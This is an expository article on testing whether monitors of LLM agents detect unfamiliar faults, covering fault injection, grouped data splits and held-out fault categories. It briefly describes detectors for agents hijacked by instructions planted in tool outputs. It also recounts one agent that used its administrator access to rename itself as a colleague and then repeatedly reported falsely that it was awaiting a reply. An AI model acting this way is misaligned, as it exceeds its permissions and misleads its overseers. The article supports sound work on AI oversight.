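# Testing whether AI-agent fault monitors detect kinds of fault they were not designed for

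## What an agent fault monitor is and what it can be tested on

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task step by step, calling tools such as a database, a web search or a payment service and reading what they return. An agent fault monitor is a separate procedure that reads the record of each run and flags runs in which something has gone wrong. Some monitors read the record after the run has ended, and others follow the run live. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes the live kind as automated monitoring that flags anomalies and then either halts the agent or brings in a person. It links the need for such monitoring to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and sent messages.

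Developers usually test a monitor by deliberately introducing faults into agent runs and counting how many of the faulty runs it flags. Often the same people build the monitor and introduce the faults, using the same list of possible faults for both. A high score may then show only that the monitor detects the faults it was designed for. Testing whether it detects other kinds requires choosing different faults and carefully defining what counts as a fault.

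### Runs, faults and failures

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write a run as an instruction followed by a sequence of steps:

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

Here I is the instruction, r is the text the model writes before it acts, a is the action (typically a tool call with its arguments) and o is what the action returns. In an invented example, a customer tells a shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived broken. The agent calls an order-lookup tool, which returns the item, the price and the delivery date. It calls a policy tool, which returns a 30-day limit. It then calls the refund tool for £40, receives a confirmation and writes back to the customer. The monitor's input is the log of those messages, calls and results, sometimes with other data such as how long each call took.

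The terms for what can go wrong come from older work on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. Suppose the order-lookup tool returns yesterday's copy of a record, which is the fault. The agent then wrongly believes that nobody has refunded the kettle yet, which is the error. If the agent refunds it again, that is the failure. If it checks the payment ledger first and stops, the fault and the error have occurred without a failure. A fault can also stay dormant, for example when the outdated record belongs to an order nobody asks about.

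Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They classify a malformed tool call that the agent corrects as a recovered error, and an unauthorised disclosure as a safety failure even if the final answer is right.

Runs with a planned fault often don't fail, which matters for scoring. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) planned a tool fault in each of 2,100 runs of four agents, and 45.6% of the runs still ended with a correct answer. In 118 runs the fault never fired, because the agent never made the call it was attached to. A "partial success" fault, which shortens or degrades a tool's result, fired in 307 runs, but 84 of those were unaffected because the result contained nothing to degrade. The same fault can also cause only some agents to fail. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) asked five agent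 set-ups for India's current population and replaced the tool's up-to-date figure with the one from the 2011 census. Three presented the old figure as current, and two noticed the year and gave a recent number.

Whoever grades a monitor therefore has to decide whether it should flag faults or failures. In Kaynar and colleagues' data, a monitor that flagged every run without a correct answer, and no others, would flag 54.4% of the faulted runs. It would get a perfect score for detecting failures but a mediocre one for detecting faults, because it would miss the other 45.6% of faulted runs.

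### Four kinds of monitor

The oldest kind of monitor is a set of hand-written checks. A developer writes down a property that every good run should have, and code tests each run for it. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, describes a five-line check that tests only whether the last step is empty or a bare tool call, either of which means the agent stopped without answering. Another check recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results it received. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, study a suite of such checks for an agent chat interface, where one rule is that delivering the same event twice must leave the visible conversation unchanged. These checks draw only on what their author foresaw. *ARGUS* (2026), which concerns the health of particle-physics detectors, points out that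 a rule inspects only the quantities it names, so it misses any fault that leaves those quantities unchanged, however severe the fault becomes.

A one-class detector needs no list of faults. Developers fit it to healthy runs alone, and it flags departures from them. Dubey's version turns each step into 43 to 60 numbers covering the content of the output, the model's uncertainty about its own words, the tool called, the time taken and so on. A small network fitted to healthy runs predicts the next step's numbers, and the size of the prediction error is that step's "surprise". Slow drift makes no single step very surprising, so the monitor keeps a running total:

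Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

In this formula, zₜ is the standardised surprise at step t and κ is a fixed allowance. The total falls back to zero under ordinary noise but grows under a small, persistent shift. Dubey takes the highest total from each run in a separate set of healthy runs and, for a false-alarm budget of 5%, sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of those totals.

The drawback is that such a detector measures difference, which may be harmless. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes a monitor that records the normal ranges of generic statistics, such as how often objects in a video game move or vanish, and notes that the monitor responds to change whether or not the program fails. Changing the underlying model can also trigger it. When Dubey fitted the monitor to runs of one small open model and applied it to runs of another on a matched task, it flagged 75% of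 the healthy runs.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of good and bad runs. To make theirs, Liu and colleagues took successful expert runs, altered one step in each (a wrong argument, a pointless loop, a signal that the task was already complete) and had a language model write the rest of the run. Pairing every altered run with its original gave 63,484 labelled runs. They then fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on these runs to output a verdict and, for a bad run, the number of the first bad step.

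A language-model judge needs no fitting, because the developer simply gives a general-purpose model the run and some instructions and asks for a verdict. Dubey tested one such judge, the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts. It detected 54.8% of the faulty cases and flagged 5.2% of the healthy ones. The judge and the one-class monitor missed different kinds of fault. The judge caught every case of an agent drifting off its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, all of which the monitor caught. Identifying the type of fault is harder than detecting that there is one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, asked judges which of ten fault types a run contained, and the best judge, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time.

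Real monitors mix these. Kaynar and colleagues first had a language model alone decide whether an agent's final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. Their later version checks in code whether the answer's main values appear in any tool output, recomputes sums and averages where it can, and uses the language model only to judge whether the agent answered a different question from the one posed.

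### Fault injection and fault ontologies

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a known fault, so that the right verdict is known in advance. Zhang and colleagues do this with interceptors that sit between an agent and whatever it calls. A configuration specifies where the fault occurs (this tool, that hand-over to another agent), when it occurs (this input, the second call) and what it does (delay the response by about 15 seconds, corrupt its content, redirect the call). The injector records what it did in a separate file, which the monitor never receives. For each input, the researchers also record a run with no fault active, called the clean parent, and compare the faulty runs with it to check whether each fault left its intended trace. There are 275 runs in total, since each of the five applications has five inputs, and each input is run with ten fault types and once without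 a fault.

Other injectors work on recordings. Mazumder and Lia replay an agent's stored tool responses and change exactly one. The agent continues live once its behaviour diverges from the recording. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) edits a run's record, its final response, the state of the environment or the criterion for judging the run. It pairs each edited version with a matched control that lacks the targeted fault, with 49 pairs for each of 13 fault families, 637 in all.

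"Fault families" and "fault types" are entries in what can be called a fault ontology, which is the list of categories that guided the monitor or the injector and the rules for telling them apart. The rules matter as much as the list. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, writes its rules as questions. For example, to decide whether an agent relied on invented information, the annotator must point to the exact claim or value and say whether the agent acted on it, since harmless wording does not count.

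The best-known list of failure modes for agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for systems in which several language-model agents work together. It has 14 failure modes in three categories, derived from close reading of 150 runs with expert annotators, who reached an agreement of κ = 0.88 (1 would be perfect, 0 no better than chance). The accompanying dataset has more than 1,600 annotated runs.

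| MAST category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; being unaware of when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; derailing from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
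| Task verification | Stopping too early; verifying incompletely or not at all; verifying incorrectly |

These modes describe behaviour, and most could be caused by several different faults. An agent may repeat a step because a tool timed out or because it lost its history. A mode can also appear in a successful run. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled 310 runs of agents that diagnose computer outages and found step repetition in over 90% of the successful runs of one model, Kimi-K2. Checking the same reading twice is normal when diagnosing outages, so a monitor that treated step repetition as a fault would flag almost all of that model's successful runs.

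MAST is one of many ways to classify agent faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) derived 34 fault types from 385 bug reports and code fixes in agent software instead of from runs, and it lists symptoms and root causes separately. Classifications can also be finer or coarser. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted the same 961 failures twice, once into eight fixed categories and once into groups induced from the failures themselves. The fixed category "incomplete" held 264 failures, which the induced grouping spread across 163 groups. This matters for testing because a failure can be a new kind under the fine scheme and a new instance of an old kind under the coarse one.

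No list of faults is complete, and some authors acknowledge this about their own. Zhang and colleagues say their ten types cover major operational failures, but they do not claim the list is exhaustive. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for multi-agent systems, compares its target failures with MAST and reports that most fall in MAST's first two categories and few involve task verification.

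### A monitor for the refund agent

The invented refund agent needs its own fault ontology. Suppose its developers choose five categories of fault and inject each in several settings. A setting is one concrete version of a category, defined by the tool, the step, the values and the severity.

| Fault category | What goes wrong | Some settings |
|---|---|---|
| Tool timeout | A tool does not answer in time | Order lookup on the first call; refund tool after it has accepted the request |
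| Malformed result | A result breaks its expected format | Price field missing; record cut off halfway |
| Repeated call | The same call goes out again with the same arguments | Policy lookup three times; refund request twice |
| Wrong tool | A call reaches a tool that does not fit the step | Store credit in place of a card refund; exchange form in place of order lookup |
| Stale data | A tool returns an outdated record | Order status one day old; last year's refund policy |

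The list is plausible. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects seven classes of fault, including timeouts, malformed outputs and stale context, and Zhang and colleagues' ten types include repeated and misdirected tool calls. The developers train a classifier on runs with these faults and on the clean runs they were made from. The classifier gives every run a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a threshold the developers choose. For this agent, a failure means refunding the wrong amount or the wrong person, refusing money the customer was owed, or leaving a customer without an answer.

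### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Three numbers describe how well a monitor separates faulty from healthy runs. The figures in the first three calculations are made up.

The detection rate is the share of faulty runs that the monitor flags: 45 flagged out of 60 faulty runs gives 45/60 = 75%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that it flags: 6 out of 120 gives 6/120 = 5%.

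AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random faulty run gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two faulty runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the faulty run scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC = 3/4 = 0.75.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything detects every fault. Estimating the false-alarm rate reliably requires enough healthy runs. *ARGUS* reports no false alarms for its learned monitor on a test with 2,720 faulty records and only 80 clean ones. If the records are independent, zero false alarms in 80 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3.7%.

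AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors but can mislead anyone who plans to run one. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs that another group assembled, Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745. At the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected 4.8% of the failures. The monitor usually scored failed runs higher than healthy ones, but the threshold that separated them in one deployment was wrong for the other.

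### Three tests and the claim each one addresses

All three numbers depend on which faulty runs the test includes. The literature has no standard names for the ways to choose these runs, so the names in this table describe what the tester holds out.

| Test | What the monitor has not met | Refund agent | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-ontology | New settings of known categories | A timeout in a tool that never timed out in training | The monitor recognises a known category beyond the examples used to build it |
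| Held-out-ontology | Whole categories | A fault in which the agent loses the order number midway | The monitor detects kinds of fault that its designers did not build it for |
| Natural-failure arm | Failures that nobody injected | Refunds that went wrong in ordinary use, scored beside healthy runs from the same source | The monitor detects the failures that this agent actually has |

Most published scores for trained monitors belong in or near the first row. Liu and colleagues, for instance, reserved a tenth of the runs in every task for testing. Those runs were new to the classifier, but their anomalies were of the same three types it had trained on. This is a fair test of whether the classifier learned those types, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would detect a fourth.

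The main difficulty with the second row is making sure that a category played no role in building the monitor. The tester can inspect a trained classifier's training set. But a language-model judge was trained on a large part of the internet, and nobody can show that stale data or timeouts were absent from that text. Feng, Srivastava and Laidlaw (2026) ran into this problem with monitors for misaligned model behaviour in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Failures that are truly new to off-the-shelf models are difficult to find, so they trained their own monitors on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven other datasets.

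Faults can influence the design of a one-class detector even though it never trains on them. The monitor in *Blind to What They Can Fix* missed 42% of the failures in a first round of tests and 20% in a second, and its developers revised it after each round. Those failures therefore helped shape the monitor, although it was fitted without fault labels.

The third row includes failures that no designer would think of injecting. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. None of the refund monitor's five categories describes this failure. The mix of natural failures may also differ considerably from any injected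 mix, so a monitor's score on one may not predict its score on the other.

The rows form only a rough ranking, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on those ranked lower. Natural failures can come from familiar faults. If the refund agent's payment provider is slow every Monday, most of a natural sample may be timeouts, and a monitor could score well on it while missing every unfamiliar kind of fault. A new category can also be easier to detect than an old one. In Zhang and colleagues' set, a failed tool leaves an explicit error status in the log, which a monitor might detect without any earlier exposure to the category, whereas a corrupted output looks normal until someone compares it with the clean run.

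## Holding out fault settings within known categories

The refund agent's developers may already know that their classifier flags a timeout in the order-lookup tool on the first call. A same-ontology test changes only the fault's settings to check whether the classifier also flags a timeout in the policy tool on the fourth call.

### Listing the settings and reserving some

The tester first lists every way a category can vary. The injection configurations of Zhang and colleagues, which specify where, when and how a fault occurs, are a good model. Five dimensions cover most agent faults. The values below are invented.

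| Dimension | Settings used to build the classifier | Reserved settings |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Timeout in order lookup or refund tool | Timeout in policy tool |
| Step of onset | Repeated call at steps 1 to 3 | Repeated call at step 6 |
| Severity | Order record 1, 7 or 30 days old | 14 days old; one year old |
| Corrupted value | Price field empty or "N/A" | Price field holding a date |
| Wording | "Request timed out" | "No response from upstream server" |

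The step at which a fault begins affects what evidence the monitor has for detecting it. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may contradict an injected error in time, contradict it only after it has influenced the run, or never contradict it. For example, a stale order record at step 1 may conflict with the payment ledger at step 3, and a monitor can detect the conflict. If the same stale record appears just before the refund, the monitor has nothing to compare it with.

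Paraphrases of one sentence are barely different settings, so they need to stay on the same side of the split between development and testing. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, groups variants that share a core into families and keeps each family whole, with 18 for development and 42 for testing in each subject domain.

Testers should measure a fault's severity as well as set it, because the same setting can have different effects. Zhang and colleagues used a single delay of about 15 seconds, so their data cannot be used to test a monitor on a delay of a different length. That delay added a median of 15.0 seconds to tool calls, but hand-overs between agents took anywhere from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more than in the clean run, because the receiving agent's own working time varied.

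### Keeping each parent on one side of the split

Reserving settings isn't enough, because many injected runs share the same task. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), each of 218 tasks has 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones, for an average total of about 31. If a tester randomly set aside a fifth of those runs for testing, a typical test run would share its task with about 25 training runs.

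A worked example shows the damage. Suppose the refund developers make 200 runs from 20 customer requests, ten per request. Some requests allow more faults than others: for ten of them, eight of the ten runs are faulty, and for the other ten only two are. The developers then split the runs at random. Imagine a classifier that knows nothing about faults and only recognises order numbers. It scores each test run by the share of faulty training runs with that order number, which is roughly 0.8 or 0.2. Counting ties as half,

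AUROC = 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

A grouped split assigns whole requests, rather than individual runs, to training or testing. Fourteen requests go to training and six to testing, each with all its runs. The order numbers in the test set no longer appear in training, so the classifier cannot look them up. It gives every run the same score, and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

Giving every request the same share of faulty runs would remove this shortcut, but near-copies would remain. Two runs of the kettle request with the price missing may differ by only a few words, so a classifier trained on one can match the other. Splitting runs of the same request between training and test sets can also lower a score. If only the clean kettle run is in training, the classifier can label the faulty run healthy because the two are so similar. The grouped split removes both distortions.

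It does not remove differences between types of request. If requests that end in a refund allow more faults than refusals do, a classifier can learn to flag refunds in general, and this carries over to new customers. Balancing faulty and clean runs within each parent, or comparing them only within a parent, fixes this. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far pooled and within-group comparisons can differ on ordinary runs, with no injected faults. A predictor given only each task's failure rate reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 over all runs together, but exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task by the same agent. More than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled figure compared runs of different tasks or agents.

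Trained monitors do exploit such shortcuts. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained classifiers to recognise attacked agent sessions from 80 tasks, splitting the sessions into training and test sets either at random or by task, so that no task appeared in both sets. With features such as the tool's name and the length of its response, AUROC was 0.898 under the random split and 0.640 under the split by task. With features drawn from the text of the calls, it was 0.992 and 0.891. Even the lower figures may overstate performance, because the healthy sessions came from eight language models and the attacks all targeted one. A classifier could gain something by recognising the model, and splitting by task does not prevent this.

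Holding out fault settings can give misleadingly high scores when the training and test data share the same sources, as research on machine bearings shows most clearly. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) trained a network on vibration recordings made under three of four operating conditions. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the fourth condition with bearings used in training, but only 0.54 on new bearings. They also examined 18 bearing papers from 2025, of which nine split their data by operating condition and eight split it at random.

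A grouped split usually leaves fewer parents for training, which can itself weaken a classifier and confuse the comparison. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained network fixed and changed only the test recordings. They also showed in a simulation that leakage can lead a developer to pick the wrong model. On leaked data, a logistic regression looked better than a small decision tree and exceeded the theoretical maximum accuracy of 90.3%, but the tree did better on new bearings once training covered four or more.

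Developers can quickly check a monitor they have already trained in the same way, by changing only the test set. They delete the test cases that share a parent with the training data and recompute the score. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of test cases shared a source rule with the training data, but removing them only changed the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.962. Overlap therefore doesn't prove that a score is inflated, though it is a reason to check. The score did fall in one of the study's domains, from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 test cases remained in that domain.

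Readers can rarely tell from a published score how the data was split. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) notes that splitting by question and splitting by answer give training and test sets of nearly identical size, so the sizes don't reveal which method was used. It helps when a paper reports the overlap between its partitions, as *Dream2Discern* (2026) does for a monitor of multi-agent systems. In its data, 19 groups of runs from a common source task are spread across more than one partition, which affects 26 test runs.

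### Between the trained settings and beyond them

Even with a sound split, the held-out settings differ in how far they lie from the trained ones. If the classifier trained on order records that were 1, 7 and 30 days old, a 14-day-old record tests interpolation (a value between trained values), while a year-old record tests extrapolation (a value outside the trained range).

Evaluators should report the two results separately because they can reveal different weaknesses. A classifier that fails at 14 days has probably learned the three ages it was trained on and not staleness. One that passes at 14 days but fails at a year has learned something more general that doesn't extend to a year. Evaluators should also test settings both above and below the trained range, since testing only more severe faults can make a classifier look better than it is. For example, a classifier trained on delays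 of 15 to 60 seconds might flag any delay above ten seconds, in which case it will catch a five-minute delay but miss a four-second one.

Testing on faults more severe than any in training doesn't prevent leakage either. In another experiment, Vieira and colleagues removed all severe faults from training and then tested on severe faults. AUROC was 0.87 when every test bearing was new and 0.90 when some of the severe recordings came from bearings that the training data included in a healthier state.

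Tools have no natural order, so no tool lies between two others. For a monitor that counts calls by tool name, any new tool is therefore outside the trained range. If a monitor instead converts a tool's name and output into a numerical representation of their meaning, a new tool such as "gift-card refund" may be close to a familiar one such as "card refund".

### One change at a time

New fault settings often come with new tasks, tools, programs or agent models. Holding out each of these exposes a different kind of memorisation.

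| Held out | Refund agent | What the monitor may have memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New customer requests | Order numbers, products, the usual course of a request |
| Tool | A gift-card tool absent from training | Tool names and output formats |
| Program | Another shop's refund agent, with its own prompts and control code | Typical run length, order of steps, usual timing |
| Agent model | The same agent running on another language model | Phrasing and habits of the model |

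An agent's model can change while its tasks, tools and program stay the same, and that alone can cause many false alarms, as it did for Dubey's one-class monitor. The effect of a new program is harder to isolate because a new program usually brings new tools and tasks. The available data also limit what a tester can hold out. Zhang and colleagues' five applications all run on one language model, so a tester can hold out an application with the model fixed but can't hold out a model.

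Suppose the refund classifier detects 90% of timeouts in its original setting but 50% in another shop's agent, which has different tools and a different model. The developers can't tell whether to add examples from more tools, reset the threshold or retrain for the new model. If they change only the tools and detection falls to 55%, they have reason to start by adding examples from more tools.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes an evaluation of this kind. It covers attacks in which somebody plants instructions in a tool's output to redirect the agent, but the design also applies to faults. The main dataset has 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains, such as banking and e-mail, and no two domains share a tool. The paper compares three simple detectors. The first used ten behavioural features that don't identify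 specific tools, such as the number of calls. The second used those features plus a count of calls to each known tool. The third was a small neural network that read the sequence of tool names along with the ten features.

Holding out tasks had little effect on detection. On 35 unseen tasks, AUROC rose by 0.023 for the detector with tool counts and fell by 0.020 for the sequence network, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Zavrak's large drop on new tasks is consistent with this, because his tasks used different subsets of tools, so a tool's name helped to identify the task, whereas all tasks within one of Abbasi and colleagues' domains share a tool set.

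Holding out a whole domain, including all its tools, reversed the ranking of the three detectors. The sequence network went from best to worst in all five held-out domains, and the detector that ignored tool names became the best. Because a new domain changes more than the tools, the researchers tried to isolate the effect of the tools by going back to the original test runs and hiding a growing share of the tool names, leaving everything else as it was.

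| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-alarm rate, all tools known | False-alarm rate, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour and tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The rankings crossed when about half the tool calls went to unknown tools. No training run had contained an unknown tool, so the network's internal code for "unknown tool" had never been trained. Because the experiment changed only one thing, its results suggest that this untrained code pushed healthy runs towards the attack side. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names in training with the code, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid, and the AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794. Unknown tools did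 not explain every bad threshold, because the threshold also failed in new domains for a detector that represented each step by its meaning and so had no untrained code.

In their last test, detectors trained on the synthetic runs did no better than chance on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models, scoring between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector scored 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the benchmark was learnable. But AgentDojo differed from the synthetic runs in tools, tasks, attack construction, the origin of its runs and the meaning of its labels, and the researchers write that they cannot say which difference caused the failure.

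### Fault diagnosis on programs the classifier has not met

Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, held out programs. These programs train neural networks and are not agents, but the faults are injected and the question is the same. The dataset has 5,542 training runs of 38 programs from Stack Overflow. Each run has a deliberate mutation, such as a wrong loss function or a badly configured layer. Using measurements from the first five passes through the training data, a classifier had to identify which of four types of fault a run contained.

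Jahan scored it by balanced accuracy, which is the share of each fault type it identified correctly, averaged over the types. Guessing would score 0.25. It scored 0.469 when runs of the same program could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.279 when whole programs were held out. The gap is 0.190, with a 95% interval from 0.053 to 0.258. The interval is wide because Jahan resampled whole programs, and 38 programs is a small sample no matter how many runs each one has. Similarly, the refund developers' 200 runs from 20 requests contain far less information than 200 independent runs would.

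A drop on new programs could mean that faults simply look different there. Jahan ran several controls to find out, using a finer version of the task with six fault types:

- The same measurements identified which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time, against 2.6% by guessing.
- After Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, so that they no longer described the runs, the within-program score was still 0.41, compared with 0.47 for the true labels.
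- Rescaling the measurements within each program, which hides much of its identity, cut the within-program score from 0.468 to 0.325 but barely changed the score on held-out programs.

The shuffled-label result is the most informative, because most of the apparent skill remained even though shuffling left nothing about the faults to learn. Switching to random forests, a more flexible classifier used by two earlier diagnosis tools, widened the four-type gap to 0.34.

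These figures are for naming a fault, which is harder than noticing one, and some detection carried over well. For runs whose loss exploded, a detector that also measured the curvature of the loss reached an AUROC of 0.977 on held-out programs after a single pass. A simpler rule, which stopped any run in the most extreme curvature group, did not carry over well. It caught 121 of 179 unstable runs when every program had helped to define the group, but only 10 of 179 when Jahan held out each program in turn. It raised no false alarms in either case, so a developer who checked only false alarms would have missed the drop in detection.

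### A pattern by fault type that did not recur

Holding out tasks also guards against overinterpreting differences between settings. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a monitor that checks each tool result against expected properties, such as a positive price, and warns the agent when one is violated. For tests on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, they learned the properties from fault-free runs of other tasks. In an audit that kept the tasks separate in this way, the monitor flagged 79.6% of faulty results that looked normal and 1.39% of clean results.

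The experiment on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, used two injected faults: a missing field and a value of the wrong type. The monitor was developed on 19 families of tasks and then run on 32 new families. The table gives the share of tasks that the same agent model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, completed.

| Fault | Development, without → with warnings | New families, without → with warnings |
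|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 8/10 → 8/10 | 12/16 → 14/16 |
| Wrong type | 6/9 → 8/9 | 13/16 → 11/16 |

In development, warnings seemed to improve task completion when the fault was a wrong type and make no difference when it was a missing field. On the new families, task completion improved with warnings for missing fields and got worse for wrong types. The monitor still detected the faults, issuing a warning in all 32 faulty runs where warnings were switched on. Each of the new differences in task completion amounts to two tasks, and with samples this small, neither pattern is good evidence about which fault benefits from warnings.

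The same work also shows how differences between tasks can be mistaken for effects of a fault. In an exploratory run on τ-bench, a simulated shop, Panthi and Abdelfattah gave one fault to the even-numbered tasks and another to the odd-numbered ones. Warnings seemed to do harm when the fault was a total that did not match its parts. They then applied both faults to each of 50 tasks, and the agent completed 35 of the 50 with the mismatched total, with or without warnings. For the refund agent, this means injecting every fault category into the same requests wherever a request allows it.

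### What passing and failing establish

A monitor that passes a grouped test on reserved settings can detect the fault category in versions it never trained on, so it has not merely memorised the injected runs. This holds at least within the range of tools, severities and programs that the test covered.

Passing this test doesn't show that a monitor can detect faults outside the known categories, or even that it responds to the fault itself. Abbasi and colleagues included a plain word-frequency classifier that scored 0.999 on their standard split and between 0.980 and 0.996 when they held out whole domains with all their tools, but 0.520 on AgentDojo. It had learned traces of the templates that generated the synthetic runs, and those templates appeared in both the training and test data of every split. Holding out settings cannot reveal that a monitor relies on a clue the injector leaves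 in every setting.

The test is still worth running because it takes little work. The developers already have the runs, the labels and the injector. A grouped split requires one extra column recording each run's parent and one round of retraining. Deleting the overlapping test cases requires no retraining.

Failing on a held-out setting is more conclusive than passing, provided the injected fault occurred and left evidence that a monitor could read. If the refund classifier flags timeouts in the order-lookup tool but misses them in the policy tool, it does not detect timeouts in general, however well it scores elsewhere. The developers can fix the classifier, or narrow their claim to the order-lookup tool, before they pay anyone to invent new fault categories or label real failures.

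## Holding out whole fault categories

A classifier that flags timeouts in every tool may still miss stale data if it has never trained on stale data. A held-out-ontology test checks for this by withholding a whole fault category from the monitor. Most of the effort goes into withholding it completely, because a category can influence a monitor through more than training examples.

### The exposure record

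The developers first list every way each fault category has already shaped the monitor. This list can be called an exposure record. Here are some invented entries for stale data in the refund agent's monitor:

| Route | How stale data shaped the monitor | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The training set includes runs with outdated order records | Delete those runs and retrain |
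| Features | The monitor computes each record's age | Drop the feature |
| Rules | A check rejects any refund policy dated before this year | Remove the check |
| Judge prompt | The prompt lists "outdated information" as a fault and gives an example | Delete both |
| Threshold | The developers lowered it until it caught most stale-data runs | Set it again without those runs |
| Model selection | They kept the classifier that did best on all five categories | Choose again using the other four |
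| Redesign | They changed the monitor after it missed a stale record | Return to the earlier version |

A monitor's redesigns are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the training set. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, the final monitor missed only 3% of 295 failures in the video game Seaquest, but its developers had redesigned it twice after earlier misses.

Some of a language-model judge's accuracy can come from being told what kinds of harm to look for. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that depart from their task in harmful ways, such as leaking or deleting data. When the prompt asked only whether a step was safe, the judge flagged 52% of the harmful runs and 44.2% of the healthy ones. When the prompt also described the categories of harm and gave examples, it flagged 62% of the harmful runs and 36.4% of the healthy ones.

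Healthy runs belong in the record too. Felicia and colleagues also tested a guardrail made of fixed text patterns. Its false-alarm rate was 18.6% on healthy runs from the templates its developers had used when writing the patterns, and 77.8% on healthy runs from new templates. A tester who reused the old healthy runs would have badly underestimated the false-alarm rate on new templates.

For a judge, the entry for the underlying model's original training has to be "unknown". A developer can claim only that they kept the category out of the judge's prompt, examples and tuning.

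### Detectors fitted only to healthy runs

One-class detectors can still have this problem even though they never train on faults, because whoever chooses the measurements that describe a run may be guided by known faults. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that robotics researchers used such detectors earlier.

An early version of Dubey's monitor, for example, caught most faults that changed the agent's behaviour, such as loops, but only 27% of 313 runs in which the injector had corrupted the content of a tool result. Dubey then added nine features that describe this content, including how far a result strays from the query, whether it is valid JSON (a standard data format), and whether a retrieved document is off topic. The injected faults included malformed JSON and wrong documents. Detection of corrupted content rose to 58%, although the monitor still trained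 only on healthy runs.

Dubey scored the same runs with and without the new features, so the comparison isolates their effect. With the new features, the monitor detected 96 more of the 313 runs and still detected every run it had caught without them. Detection of malformed JSON rose from at most 14% of 58 runs to 90%. The alarm rule may explain some of the gain, because detection of corrupted content reached only 45% when the old and new features shared a single false-alarm budget.

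A test of the later version on malformed JSON is therefore a same-ontology test, even though the training set contains no faults. To hold the category out, a tester would have to use the version without the nine features, or at least drop the features aimed at malformed results.

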